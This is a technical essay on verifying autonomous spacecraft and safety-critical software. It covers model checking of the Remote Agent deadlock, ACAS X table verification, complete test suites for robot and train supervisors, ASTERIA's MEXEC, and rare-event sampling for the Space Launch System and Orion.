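The Ames researchers offered to help, and on the Friday of the flight the Remote Agent team sent them the executive's source code as a challenge. In *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, Lowry puts the code at 10,000 lines. The team had already found the error but did not tell the researchers where it was. The researchers gave themselves the weekend to find it.

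One group read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. They passed these to a second group without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java, which the Java PathFinder program translated for SPIN. SPIN found a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

Havelund and colleagues call the in-flight deadlock "isomorphic" to the daemon's error from 1997. In both, a process checks an event counter, then goes to sleep even though an event has arrived since the check. The 1997 error would only have made the daemon miss a change. In flight, the other thread was waiting for a signal from the sleeping one, so neither woke.

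The model checker deserves only part of the credit for that weekend. The researchers already knew that there was an error and that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. People in both groups had also recognised the 1997 pattern by eye, and SPIN then confirmed their suspicion. The 1997 study is better evidence that model checking can find errors nobody suspects.

That study could not have prevented the deadlock, because the programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. It was meant to evaluate the method, and the researchers did not have the resources to check the whole executive. Still, someone reviewing the new code with the earlier error in mind might have caught the fault, even without a model checker.

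### Keeping the search small

State explosion limits model checking as well as testing. A single 32-bit counter can multiply the number of states in a model by about 4.3 billion.

The most common remedy is *abstraction*, which means leaving out details that shouldn't matter to the property. In the executive, all that matters about the event count is whether it has changed since a process last checked it. Havelund and colleagues first reset the counter to zero after every third event. This kept the model small, but three events in quick succession then looked like none, and nobody had proved that the change was harmless. They later built a tool that replaces the counter with true-or-false facts such as "the count is the same as before". When the tool can't determine whether a fact is still true, the model checker tries both possibilities.

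A model of this second kind includes everything the program can do, plus some things it can't. If a search finds no violation, the result also holds for the program, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. A model that leaves out some of the program's behaviour can instead miss real errors. All the errors found in the 1997 model were real, but it allowed only a few tasks and could have missed an error that needs more. Pecheur gives the example of a property that holds for a system of four components but fails for five.

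Another remedy is to represent states symbolically. With 100 on-off switches, the statement "switch 1 is on" describes 2⁹⁹ states, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and a symbolic model checker can process them all together. Pecheur reports that the symbolic checker SMV could process a model of a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars, with about 10⁵⁰ states, in under a minute. The model suited the method because every state was at most three transitions from the start. The method depends on the sets of states having short descriptions, and in the worst case the descriptions grow exponentially too.

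Engineers can also check the parts of a system separately. If a planner and an executive each have 10,000 states, together they may have 100 million, but checking them separately involves only 20,000. To check the executive alone, engineers must make an assumption about the messages it will receive, then check that the planner sends only messages that fit it. If they skip the second check, or if the assumption leaves out something that happens in the full system, the result for the executive may not hold there.

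SPIN saves further work by recognising steps that don't affect each other. Ten processes that each take one step can do so in 3.6 million orders. If the steps are independent, every order has the same outcome, so SPIN needs to explore only one.

Sometimes the model is still too large to search in full. *Flight Guidance System Validation Using SPIN* describes an aircraft system specification with this problem, for which the team used a partial search called supertrace. Supertrace saves memory by storing a short code for each state instead of the state itself. Two different states can share a code, and SPIN then skips the second, so a search that finds no violations doesn't prove that the property holds.

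### From the model to the spacecraft

A completed search proves that the property holds in every state the model can reach. The result applies to a spacecraft only if the model matches the code, the hardware and the surroundings, which the search cannot establish.

The 1997 model was translated from the code by hand, and it matched the code only until the programmers added to the executive. Hardware can also cause behaviour that appears in neither the code nor the model, as when an overloaded processor shut down Earth Observing-1's recorder. Wrong assumptions about the software's surroundings are just as damaging. If a model had copied that satellite's simulated transceiver, which always appeared to be switched on, checking it would have wrongly shown that the faulty check could never block a downlink.

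For these reasons, Pecheur treats a counterexample as more informative than a clean result. Engineers can trace a counterexample to a mistake in the design or the model, but a search that finds nothing leaves some doubt. A clean result also gives no failure rate. It is evidence that the software has no fault of a particular kind, and it is only as strong as the evidence for the model.

### Searching the real program

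Searching the program itself is one way to avoid a mismatch between model and code. Lindsey and Pecheur did this with the tool described in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*. Livingstone, the part of the Remote Agent that diagnosed faults, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft and listed the combinations of faults that could explain them, most likely first.

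Livingstone PathFinder runs the real diagnosis program with a simulated spacecraft. A script defines which commands and faults can occur. For example, a script might specify three commands in a fixed order and one of three faults before, between or after them, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 runs. The tool saves the state before each step so that it can return and try the alternatives. After each step, it compares the diagnosis with the faults it has simulated.

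Lindsey and Pecheur tested a newer version of Livingstone on the propulsion system of the X-34, a prototype space vehicle. The model of this system had about 10⁵⁵ states. In a little over three hours, the tool covered all 10,216 states that their larger script led to, but that script included only a tiny part of what could happen.

The number of errors reported depended heavily on the test oracle. When the tool required at least one of Livingstone's explanations to match the simulated faults exactly, it reported 9,621 errors, of which all but 137 were trivial. For example, a valve that sticks in its current position has no visible effect until something tries to move it, so no diagnosis program could detect the fault before then. A looser oracle reported an error only if every explanation included a fault that had not occurred. It found five errors, all worth investigating. But it could never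 flag a diagnosis of "no faults", however many faults had occurred.

In one of the five, a valve stuck open after a command to close. Livingstone instead diagnosed a fault in the sensor that reports the valve's position, because the fault probabilities in Livingstone's model needed adjusting. Another search, with an earlier version of Livingstone, exposed a bug in the program's function for saving and restoring its state. A search of an abstract model of the program would probably have missed the bug, because such a model would be unlikely to include that function.

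Testing the real program removes one source of doubt, but in these experiments the simulated spacecraft and the diagnosis used the same model of the propulsion system. If that model was wrong about a valve, both would be wrong in the same way and the tool would report no error. Lindsey and Pecheur chose this arrangement to test the diagnosis method separately from the model, and were working on connecting an independent simulator.

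In *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, Mahtab (2004) also ran the real software, an executive called Titan, but searched only the most likely ways for a mission to fail. Titan takes so many shortcuts in its reasoning that an accurate model of it would be hard to write and would soon be out of date. Searching by likelihood makes sense for hardware faults with known probabilities, but it would be less useful for an error like the Remote Agent's deadlock, since nobody knows in advance how likely a particular ordering of threads is.

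### Checking 648 billion encounters between aircraft

Enumeration can cover many more cases when each takes very little time to check. ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to prevent collisions between aircraft, looks up the positions and speeds of two aircraft in a large table of scores and advises the pilot, for example, to climb or not to climb. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the advice at every point in the table except where it involved one recently added instruction.

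The table has 45 values for the difference in altitude, 25 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 101 for the horizontal distance, 187 for the relative speed, 37 for its angle and 33 for the previous advice. Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 points.

At one second of computing time per point, simulation would have taken 43 years on 480 processor cores and covered only one of the many ways a pilot might respond. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a formula for the positions in which given advice is safe. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a pilot who follows the advice from such a position will never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. Checking each point in the table then took only some arithmetic. In a later version of the study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*,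 Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) ran the comparison on 480 cores in about eight days.

The 2015 comparison found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples (about 2.3% of the points) if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and 15,639,730,729 (about 2.4%) if the pilot reacts at once. A counterexample is a point where the table's advice fails the safety formula but some other advice would pass. The remaining points are not all safe, because they include points where no available advice passes.

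In one counterexample, two aircraft are about to pass safely, one climbing and the other descending. The system instructs the pilot of the climbing aircraft not to climb, and if the pilot obeys and gets no further advice, the aircraft nearly collide about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve them. They had found the same behaviour independently by simulation, so this example does not show that enumeration finds faults that sampling misses.

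Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were probably not dangerous. The first formula assumed the pilot would follow the same advice forever, but ACAS X can update its advice every second. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the number dropped to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft can accelerate.

The proof also assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who doesn't turn. The 648 billion points are still a sample, because real aircraft can be anywhere between them. ACAS X interpolates the scores between points, and the advice with the best interpolated score may not be the best at any surrounding point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test of the tables, "but not a verification".

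## Complete test suites for a robot's safety supervisor

A model checker can cover every state of a model, but the model may not match the program. A *complete test suite* is a finite set of tests, run on the program itself, that under certain assumptions every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails. Under those assumptions, a few hundred short tests can prove that a program responds correctly to every sequence of inputs, however long.

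*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) applies complete testing to a small program that protects a person working beside a robot.

### A supervisor for a welding cell

In the example, an operator and a robot share a work cell with a spot welder. The operator might stand near the welder while it is active, or use the workbench at the same time as the robot. When the safety supervisor detects such a hazard, it acts to reduce the risk. The action may pause or slow the task. Once the danger has passed, the supervisor returns the cell to normal work.

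The supervisor tracks three hazards, each of which is inactive, active or mitigated, so it has at most 3³ = 27 control states.

The expected behaviour comes from a *reference machine*, which engineers obtain in three steps.

1. They write a world model, which describes what the operator, the robot and the equipment might do, with probabilities, and which actions the supervisor could take.
2. A model checker selects a supervisor behaviour that keeps the probability of accidents within set limits. Among the acceptable behaviours, it can favour those that interrupt work least.
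3. Another tool translates the selected behaviour twice, once into the reference machine and once into C++ code for the robot's control system.

The tests then compare the generated code with the reference machine. Gleirscher and Peleska test this code because they consider its generator hard, perhaps infeasible, to verify thoroughly.

As with some of the checks on Earth Observing-1, both sides of the comparison, here the reference machine and the code, come from one model. If the world model of the welding cell leaves out a hazard, neither will handle it, and every test will still pass.

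### What it means to conform

A reference machine specifies an output and the next state for each state and input. An implementation *conforms* to it if, from the starting state, both give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

A turnstile makes a convenient small example, which Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, also use. It has two states and two inputs:

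| State | Insert a coin | Push the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked (start) | No response, becomes unlocked | Stays shut, remains locked |
| Unlocked | No response, remains unlocked | Opens, becomes locked |

The sequence push, coin, coin, push uses all four transitions in the table, but a faulty turnstile can still respond correctly to every input. If it fails to lock again after letting someone through, the fault shows only when the next person pushes the bar and gets in free.

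In *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability*, Hierons and Mousavi (2025) call it a state-transfer fault when a machine gives the right output but moves to the wrong state. Covering every transition is enough only if the implementation may give wrong outputs but never moves to the wrong state.

### Building the suite

The W-method, the classical construction, also checks where each transition leads. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent account of it. For an implementation with no more states than the reference machine, the method works as follows.

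1. Find an input sequence that reaches each state. The turnstile starts locked, so that state needs no input, and one coin reaches the unlocked state.
2. From each state, apply every input.
3. After each input, apply sequences that tell the states apart. For the turnstile, one push is enough, because the bar stays shut in one state and opens in the other.

After removing any test that is merely the beginning of a longer one, the tester has three left:

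| Test | Correct responses | What the last push checks |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Shut, shut | A push leaves the locked turnstile locked |
| Coin, coin, push | None, none, opens | A second coin leaves it unlocked |
| Coin, push, push | None, opens, shut | It locks again after someone passes |

The last test catches the broken lock. Its first two steps also confirm that a coin unlocks the turnstile.

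These eight inputs are enough to prove the implementation correct if it has at most two states. A push keeps the bar shut at the start but opens it after a coin, so the implementation must have at least two states. If it has only two, the tests have checked the output and destination of every transition. Each later input can only repeat one of those transitions, so an input sequence of any length will produce the correct outputs.

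The argument also requires that the implementation is deterministic and that the tester can reliably reset it before each test.

### Allowing for extra states

A faulty turnstile that opens without payment on the third push in a row would pass all three tests, since none of them contains three consecutive pushes. However, such a turnstile needs a third state to remember one refused push, which violates the assumption.

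A finite test suite can be complete only under some assumption about the implementation. Vaandrager and Melse point out that if the longest test has *N* inputs, an implementation could behave correctly for *N* inputs and incorrectly from then on. It would need enough states to count those inputs, so testers assume that the implementation has at most *m* states.

If the reference machine has *n* states, this allows *k* = *m* − *n* extra ones. The test suite becomes

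*T* = *C* · *I*^(≤ *k*+1) · *W*,

where *C* contains the sequences that reach each state, *I*^(≤ *k*+1) contains every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and *W* contains the sequences that tell states apart. The dots mean that the tester joins the parts in every combination.

The *k* + 1 inputs are enough because the tests show that the implementation has at least *n* different states, which leaves at most *k* others. Each of those must be within *k* inputs of a state the tests have already reached, and testing each transition out of it takes one more input.

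Allowing one extra state doubles the turnstile's suite to six tests. One of them is three pushes in a row, which exposes the free entry. With k extra states, the turnstile needs 3 × 2ᵏ tests, because it has two inputs and each extra state allows one more arbitrary input in the middle of a test.

### How many tests a real controller needs

Gleirscher and Peleska did not publish the number of tests for the welding supervisor or report any faults that the tests found. Their 2022 follow-up with Plecher, *Sound Development of Safety Supervisors*, did not either. The method is therefore supported by a mathematical argument and a set of tools, but there is no record yet of errors it has caught or missed in service.

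A complete suite for a similar controller has about 600 tests. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes the controller, a program that tells an autonomous freight train to accelerate, coast or brake. It has six states, and its inputs, such as speed and distance to the destination, fall into 28 classes.

Each of these tests has at most four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to apply an input and one to identify the resulting state. There are 614,656 possible sequences of four input classes, so the suite has about one test for every thousand sequences.

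Both the train controller and the supervisor use the H-method, which generates far fewer tests than the W-method because it is more selective about how it tells states apart. Its suites also grow exponentially with the number of extra states. If each extra state multiplied the tests by the number of inputs, the totals would be roughly:

| Extra states allowed | Turnstile, 2 inputs | Train controller, 28 input classes |
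|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 600 |
| 1 | 6 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 470,000 |
| 3 | 24 | 13 million |
| 6 | 192 | 290 billion |

Allowing for six extra states is reasonable. Vaandrager and Melse note that one additional true-or-false variable can double the number of states, so a single forgotten flag could take the train controller from six states to twelve.

They propose assuming instead that every state lies within *k* inputs of a state that the sequences in *C* reach, which covers many more implementations. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, setting *k* to 2 allows implementations with up to 9,309 states, instead of 57. Suites from the W-method give this stronger guarantee without additional tests.

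The H-method and some other methods that use fewer tests don't always give it. One of these methods produces five tests for the turnstile, which are complete if the implementation has at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five but fails on the sequence coin, push, coin, push, which is one of the six tests in the W-method's suite. For a controller whose tests run in milliseconds, the larger suite may be worth using in case the implementation has more states than assumed.

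### Justifying the assumptions

A tester who cannot see inside a program has no sensible way to set a small bound on the number of its states. Developers of safety-critical software normally have to make the source code available for analysis, which makes such a bound much easier to set.

Gleirscher and colleagues deliberately generate very simple code for the supervisor. A main loop looks at the current state and input, finds the matching condition and carries out the corresponding transition. The tester can then use ordinary text-search tools to confirm that the code uses the same control states as the reference machine. This means *m* equals *n*, so the tester doesn't have to allow for extra states.

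This check counts the states in the supervisor's own code but not those in the computer around it, such as how full a command buffer is. Tests that reset the program after four steps would never cause an overflow like the one on Earth Observing-1.

#### Continuous inputs

The train's speed and position can take infinitely many values, but the method also assumes that the controller reacts only to certain conditions, such as whether the predicted stopping point is more than 200 metres short of the destination. Inputs that satisfy the same conditions form an equivalence class, and the suite tests one input from each.

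If a programmer typed 250 instead of 200, tests with the destination 10,000 metres away and 100 metres away would both still pass. The tester therefore also has to compare the conditions in the code with those in the reference machine. Gleirscher and colleagues use text-search tools for this as well.

*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) relaxes this requirement. The tester lists all the conditions and output formulas that the implementation might use, including wrong ones, and picks inputs that would reveal any substitution. In one example, the input can be any integer, and the list has six conditions, such as "*x* is even", and five formulas, such as 2*x* and *x*². Four inputs (−11, −2, 7 and 14) are enough to represent all the integers. An input of 2 would be a poor choice because 2*x* and *x*² both equal 4 there. The tests could still miss a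 mistake that isn't on the list, such as a threshold nobody thought of.

#### The testing tools

A faulty test generator could omit a necessary test, and a faulty *test harness* (the program that runs the tests and compares the outputs) could report a failure as a pass. Gleirscher and colleagues use a separate program to check that each generated suite contains every test the theory requires, and another to check the log for skipped or altered tests. The earlier paper also proposes making small deliberate changes to the supervisor's code. The suite should fail every altered copy that behaves differently from the original.

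If all these assumptions hold, passing the suite proves that the code conforms to the reference machine. In practice, engineers are never certain that they hold, so the result supports a probability of perfection rather than a failure rate, as with all-pairs testing. Whether the reference machine keeps the operator safe depends on the world model, which these tests don't check.

### Adding tests of the whole system

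Eder and colleagues recommend complete suites only for individual software modules, because suites for an entire train or aircraft would be too large. Module tests are also unrealistic as journeys. In one of the train controller's tests, the train starts far from its destination and begins to accelerate. At the next step it is within 0.6 metres of the destination and still moving, without having passed through the distance at which it should have started to brake. The test ends with the train accelerating again.

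A sudden jump like this is useful for checking how the controller reacts to a faulty position reading, but a real train would rarely experience one. Joining several such tests would not produce a realistic trip either.

For the whole system, Eder and colleagues therefore propose scenarios in which the train follows a route through the rail network and encounters events such as an obstacle or an unreliable position reading. Most of these scenarios would run in simulators that obey the laws of motion, and the rest on a real train. The real-train tests should cover every transition the controller makes in normal operation. Since the module tests have shown that the software follows its state machine, these tests would exercise all the software's normal transitions on the actual hardware.

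This division of work is sensible, but the proof covers only the modules. The system tests are still a sample, and covering every transition does not measure how often the train will fail. Experts also have to decide which sequences of events are realistic. Eder and colleagues proposed the combination but had not yet evaluated it in detail.

### Why a planner is a poor candidate

The proposal excludes on-the-fly planning and neural networks. A planner's memory alone can have too many states to test completely. Suppose it stores a schedule of ten activities, each with 1,000 possible start times. There are then 10³⁰ possible schedules. If the planner's next decision depends on which schedule it holds, each one is a separate state, and a complete suite has to visit them all, even with no allowance for extra states.

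There is also no obvious reference machine. Many different plans may satisfy the same goals, and the Remote Agent planner chose randomly between equally good options. Engineers would more or less have to write a second planner, and trust it, to specify the one correct output for every situation.

A text search also cannot find a planner's input classes. The train controller's thresholds are written in its code, but the point at which a planner switches to a radically different plan emerges from the planner's search for a plan. Dividing the inputs into classes would require predicting the planner's behaviour, which the tests are supposed to check.

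Imprecise outputs also make controllers of physical equipment harder to test. If a tester accepts temperature errors of up to 0.5 degrees, a reading of 19.4 matches expected values of both 19.0 and 19.8. The tester then can't use it to distinguish a state that should give 19.0 from one that should give 19.8, even though those values are far enough apart to count as different. Hierons and Mousavi show that the usual methods can then miss faults, and they restore completeness by using only sequences that separate the states more strongly. This works only if such sequences exist for every pair of states.

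A project can still put a small supervisor between a planner and the equipment, as it might with a learned controller, and run a complete test suite only on the supervisor. The size of that suite depends on the supervisor's design. A supervisor that enforced the 19-minute limit on Earth Observing-1's imager by counting seconds would need more than 1,140 states. If a separate timer supplied the input "time is up", two states might be enough, but the timer would need its own tests.

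## Choosing fault scenarios for ASTERIA, the Space Launch System and Orion

Complete test suites work for small supervisors, but a spacecraft's *fault management*, the software that detects and responds to failures, may have to deal with thousands of possible faults in any combination. If testers draw these faults as rarely as real ones occur, almost every run will have no faults for the software to handle.

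A hypothetical spacecraft has 100 components, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission. About 90% of simulated missions contain no failure, 9% contain one, and fewer than 0.5% contain two or more. Each of the 4,950 possible pairs of failures occurs in one mission in a million, so 10,000 runs will include only about 50 of the pairs. If only one pair would destroy the spacecraft, the testers will probably not see it in those runs.

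Measuring the probability of such a rare event takes longer still. With N runs and a true failure probability of p, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p) ÷ N, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out. For small p, the typical error is therefore about 1 ÷ √(pN) of the true value. Reducing it to 10% requires pN = 100, or about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) likewise states that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a one-in-a-million pair, that is 100 million runs, or just over three years at one second each.

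Three NASA projects chose their fault scenarios more deliberately. The engineers who added a planner to ASTERIA, a small satellite, first listed the interactions that could cause harm. For the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, engineers catalogued failures and ran them on several kinds of simulator. The team for the Orion crew capsule kept random sampling but steered it towards catastrophic failures.

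### ASTERIA: starting from the hazards

ASTERIA was a briefcase-sized space telescope. It left the International Space Station in November 2017 for a 90-day mission, met its main goals, and then became a testbed for new software, including MEXEC, an onboard planner and executive. Operators send MEXEC a *task network*, which lists tasks, the conditions each one needs, and its expected effects. The planner schedules the tasks, and the executive checks their conditions again as they run.

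*A Formal Model for Assurance Case Development and Efficient Testing* (Smith, Feather and Huntsberger, 2019) presents an *assurance case*, a structured argument from evidence to a claim, that running MEXEC would be safe. That claim depends on two others: that MEXEC would not corrupt the satellite's software or data, and that its interactions with the operators and the flight software would be safe.

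Standard software checks already dealt with corruption, so the team concentrated on the interactions. They had to show that they had identified every plausible hazard and that each was under control. The first is harder to show, because a team can only test for hazards that somebody has thought of.

The team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards. In STPA, analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, then trace each command or report, for example from the operator to the planner. They consider what would happen if the command or report were wrong or missing, or if it started or ended too early or too late. For each dangerous deviation, they write a scenario that could cause it and a constraint that would prevent it.

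The team analysed 26 potential interactions this way. In one, an operator writes a task network that could run unsafely. The constraint is that someone must check the network for unsafe paths before uploading it. The work took six one-hour meetings with the satellite and MEXEC engineers, plus the analysts' preparation between meetings.

Testers can turn each of the 26 rows into a test, however rarely the situation would arise in flight. Testing every pair of interactions going wrong together would mean covering only 325 pairs. As with all-pairs testing, passing every test would not give a probability of failure.

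#### Covering pairs of transitions

For some components, the team proposed generating tests from a *statechart*, a state-machine diagram that can also show components running side by side. Each test is a path through the chart. Suppose a component can take transition T1 or T2, and later U1 or U2. The paths T1–U1 and T2–U2 together use all four transitions, but they miss a fault that occurs only if T1 leaves a buffer nearly full and U2 then overflows it.

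Smith and colleagues therefore applied all-pairs selection to transitions instead of input values. The tester gives the test generator the chart's rules as constraints, so that it doesn't produce impossible paths, such as one that finishes a task that never started. The generator then chooses valid paths until every possible pair of transitions appears in at least one. This saves nothing with only two choices, because all four paths are needed, but the saving grows with the number of choices, as it does for input values. The team's poster illustrates the method but doesn't report how many tests they ran or what bugs the tests found.

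In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, Smith, Feather and colleagues (2020) report that the hazard analysis was useful. It confirmed that protections existed for the known hazards and drew attention to one protection that needed particular care to implement. It also identified possible hazards in MEXEC's more advanced functions, which the first flight experiments would not use. The satellite's engineers found the assurance case helpful for discussion but did not adopt it for their formal reviews. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to depart from JPL's established review style.

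#### What MEXEC did in orbit

Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020), in *MEXEC*, report that MEXEC ran in flight on ASTERIA from 4 to 20 September 2019 and carried out observations of a star, an asteroid, the Moon and New York City. However, the experiment only reproduced the satellite's ordinary command sequences. A simple scheduler put the tasks in a fixed order, and MEXEC's planning ability "was not seriously exercised". As a precaution, the software would clear the remaining tasks and stop MEXEC if anything departed from the plan.

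The task networks ran as expected, except for an occasional one-second delay caused by how MEXEC rounded the time. The same delay had appeared in ground tests.

Ground tests had also revealed a more serious timing problem. When a task started one of the satellite's command sequences, the flight software reported completion as soon as the sequence began, so MEXEC could have started the next task while the sequence was still running. The team prevented this by adding a condition that no sequence could be running when a task began. The hazard analysis looks for deviations such as a report that arrives too early, but according to Troesch and colleagues, this one was found on the testbed.

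The second experiment was meant to test in orbit how MEXEC reacts to events, but the team ran it on the ground testbed instead. JPL's *Arcsecond Space Telescope Enabling Research in Astrophysics (ASTERIA)* dates the last successful contact with the spacecraft to 5 December 2019.

In that experiment, MEXEC had to manage the momentum that builds up as outside forces turn the satellite. If the momentum exceeds a certain limit, the original fault protection resets the satellite, and the upcoming observations are lost. In all four cases, MEXEC detected the build-up at a lower threshold, reduced the momentum and resumed observing. The momentum always crossed that threshold between tasks, so the run did not show how MEXEC would handle the same problem during an observation.

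*Task-Based Commanding*, by Troesch, Mirza and colleagues, describes a further test on a development computer in September 2020, with three simulated faults in the system that points the satellite. MEXEC correctly stopped an imaging task during one fault and correctly carried on during the other two because they cleared before they could affect a task.

These are demonstrations on a few chosen scenarios. The flight is good evidence that MEXEC could work alongside the existing software, but the evidence that it can replan comes entirely from tests on the ground. The advanced functions in which the analysts had seen possible hazards never ran on the satellite.

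### The Space Launch System: dividing the work between simulators

Some rocket failures spread too quickly for people to respond, so the Space Launch System has software that monitors for failures and reacts to them, if necessary by aborting the flight. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues report in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy* that its fault management uses over 200 algorithms. Engineers had to consider more than 1,600 failure scenarios and more than 30,000 *failure modes*, the particular ways parts can fail.

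Those 30,000 modes form about 450 million pairs, and even the 1,600 scenarios form about 1.3 million.

NASA runs each algorithm in several settings:

| Setting | What it is | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Analysis Model | State machine | Finding problems early |
| Vehicle Management End-to-End Testbed | Physics-based simulation | Finding problems early |
| Software Development Facility | Software laboratory | Formal tests |
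| Systems Integration Laboratory | Laboratory for the integrated system | Formal tests, including normal flight |

The state machine and the physics simulation can reveal different mistakes. State-machine runs are good for checking logic, such as whether a detected engine failure leads to the right response or whether two responses conflict. But a state machine typically treats "failure detected" as a single step. A physics simulation can show whether the pressure in a failing engine would cross the alarm threshold soon enough for the crew to escape, and whether a healthy engine might cross it too.

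False alarms matter because an unnecessary abort ends a good mission. For each failure scenario, NASA estimates how many crew losses an abort algorithm would prevent and compares this with the risk of a false alarm. NASA then adds up each algorithm's results across the scenarios.

Suppose a certain failure would kill the crew in 1 of every 10,000 launches, and an algorithm allows them to escape in 90% of those cases. The algorithm saves nine crews per 100,000 launches. If it also causes a false alarm once in 1,000 launches, it loses 100 missions over the same 100,000 launches, or about 11 for each crew saved. Whether that is acceptable can't be decided by calculation alone, and NASA also relies on the judgement of teams that include engineers, mission operators and the crew office.

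This calculation estimates overall risk from deliberately chosen scenarios by multiplying each scenario's result by its probability and adding the products. The total is only as accurate as those probabilities, and it leaves out any failure that isn't in the catalogue.

The Space Launch System's first flight, in November 2022, was successful and carried no crew. A flight with no serious failure can test abort algorithms only for false alarms.

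SpaceX used ordinary flights in this way to test the Falcon 9's automatic flight termination system, which can destroy a rocket that endangers people on the ground. The system ran on 13 flights in *shadow mode*, making decisions without the power to act on them, before it took over in February 2017. Its design requirement was 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Even if all 13 flights went perfectly, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 21% at the same confidence level, so nearly all of the evidence had to come from other tests and analysis.

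### Importance sampling: correcting for the extra faults

Testers can make faults more common than they really are and still estimate the true failure probability. In *importance sampling*, they draw scenarios from a distribution of their own choosing and weight each result by its true probability divided by its sampling probability:

p̂ = (1 ÷ N) × Σ Iᵢ × f(xᵢ) ÷ g(xᵢ), summing over i = 1, …, N.

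Here p̂ is the estimate, N is the number of runs, and xᵢ is the scenario in run i. Iᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes, f(xᵢ) is the scenario's true probability, and g(xᵢ) is the probability that the testers draw it.

In an invented example, a sensor and a thruster each fail in 1% of missions, independently of each other. The testers instead make each one fail in half of the simulated missions. Suppose that 1,000 runs give these results:

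| Faults | True probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Runs | Failed runs | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.01% | 25% | 3.9204 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor only | 0.99% | 25% | 0.0396 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Thruster only | 0.99% | 25% | 0.0396 | 250 | 5 | 0.0198% |
| Both | 0.01% | 25% | 0.0004 | 250 | 100 | 0.0040% |

The estimated failure probability is about 0.024%, although 10.5% of the runs failed. The weights also change the engineers' priorities. The double fault caused 100 of the 105 failed runs, but thruster-only faults account for over 80% of the estimated risk because they occur 99 times as often. Ordinary sampling would have had less than a 10% chance of producing a double fault in 1,000 runs.

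However, the testers devoted only 250 runs to fault-free missions, the most common case. A single failure in those runs would have raised the estimate from 0.024% to 0.42%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate of fault-free missions is about 1.2%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 fault-free runs. Importance sampling on faults therefore saves few runs unless other evidence covers normal operation.

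To use this method, testers must also know the true frequency of each fault and give every scenario that could fail some chance of being drawn. If they never simulate a leaking fuel tank, weighting the other results cannot make up for the omission.

Choosing a good sampling distribution is difficult when nobody knows where the failures are. Adaptive methods start with a rough distribution and shift it towards the failures as they appear. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in its numerical examples. Another version, in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), adds an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

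### Orion: copying the runs that come close to failure

Orion's fault management has to deal with failures in guidance, navigation and control before they harm the crew. *Orion GN&C Fault Management System Verification* (2016), a NASA report, proposed using a *swarm search* to look for failures that could destroy the capsule or kill the crew, then *sequential Monte Carlo* to check the safety and performance requirements. In a swarm search, many trial scenarios move towards the worst cases found so far.

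Sequential Monte Carlo copies the runs that come close to failure and continues them. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes the principle as breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In an invented example, a capsule loses control if its pointing error reaches 20 degrees.

1. Start 1,000 random runs. Suppose 100 of them reach an error of 5 degrees. Save the state of the simulator at the moment each one does.
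2. Choose 1,000 starting points at random from those 100 saved states, so each is used about ten times. Continue each copy with new random events. Suppose 80 reach 10 degrees.
3. Save those 80 states and start another 1,000 copies from them. Suppose 50 reach 20 degrees.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the three fractions:

0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

If the stages behave like independent samples, the typical error is about 20%. Ordinary sampling would need about 63,000 full runs to match the accuracy of the 3,000 partial runs here. For a one-in-a-million failure split into six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, an error of 10% would take about 32,000 partial runs instead of 100 million full ones. In practice the saving is smaller, because copies of the same run share a history and may all fail for the same reason.

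The method also requires a measurable sign that failure is getting closer. Pointing error often provides one, but the Remote Agent's deadlock gave no such sign because the software ran normally until two threads stopped. Copying a run is useful only if random events can still occur after the copy is made. If the simulator chooses every fault at the start, all the copies will end the same way.

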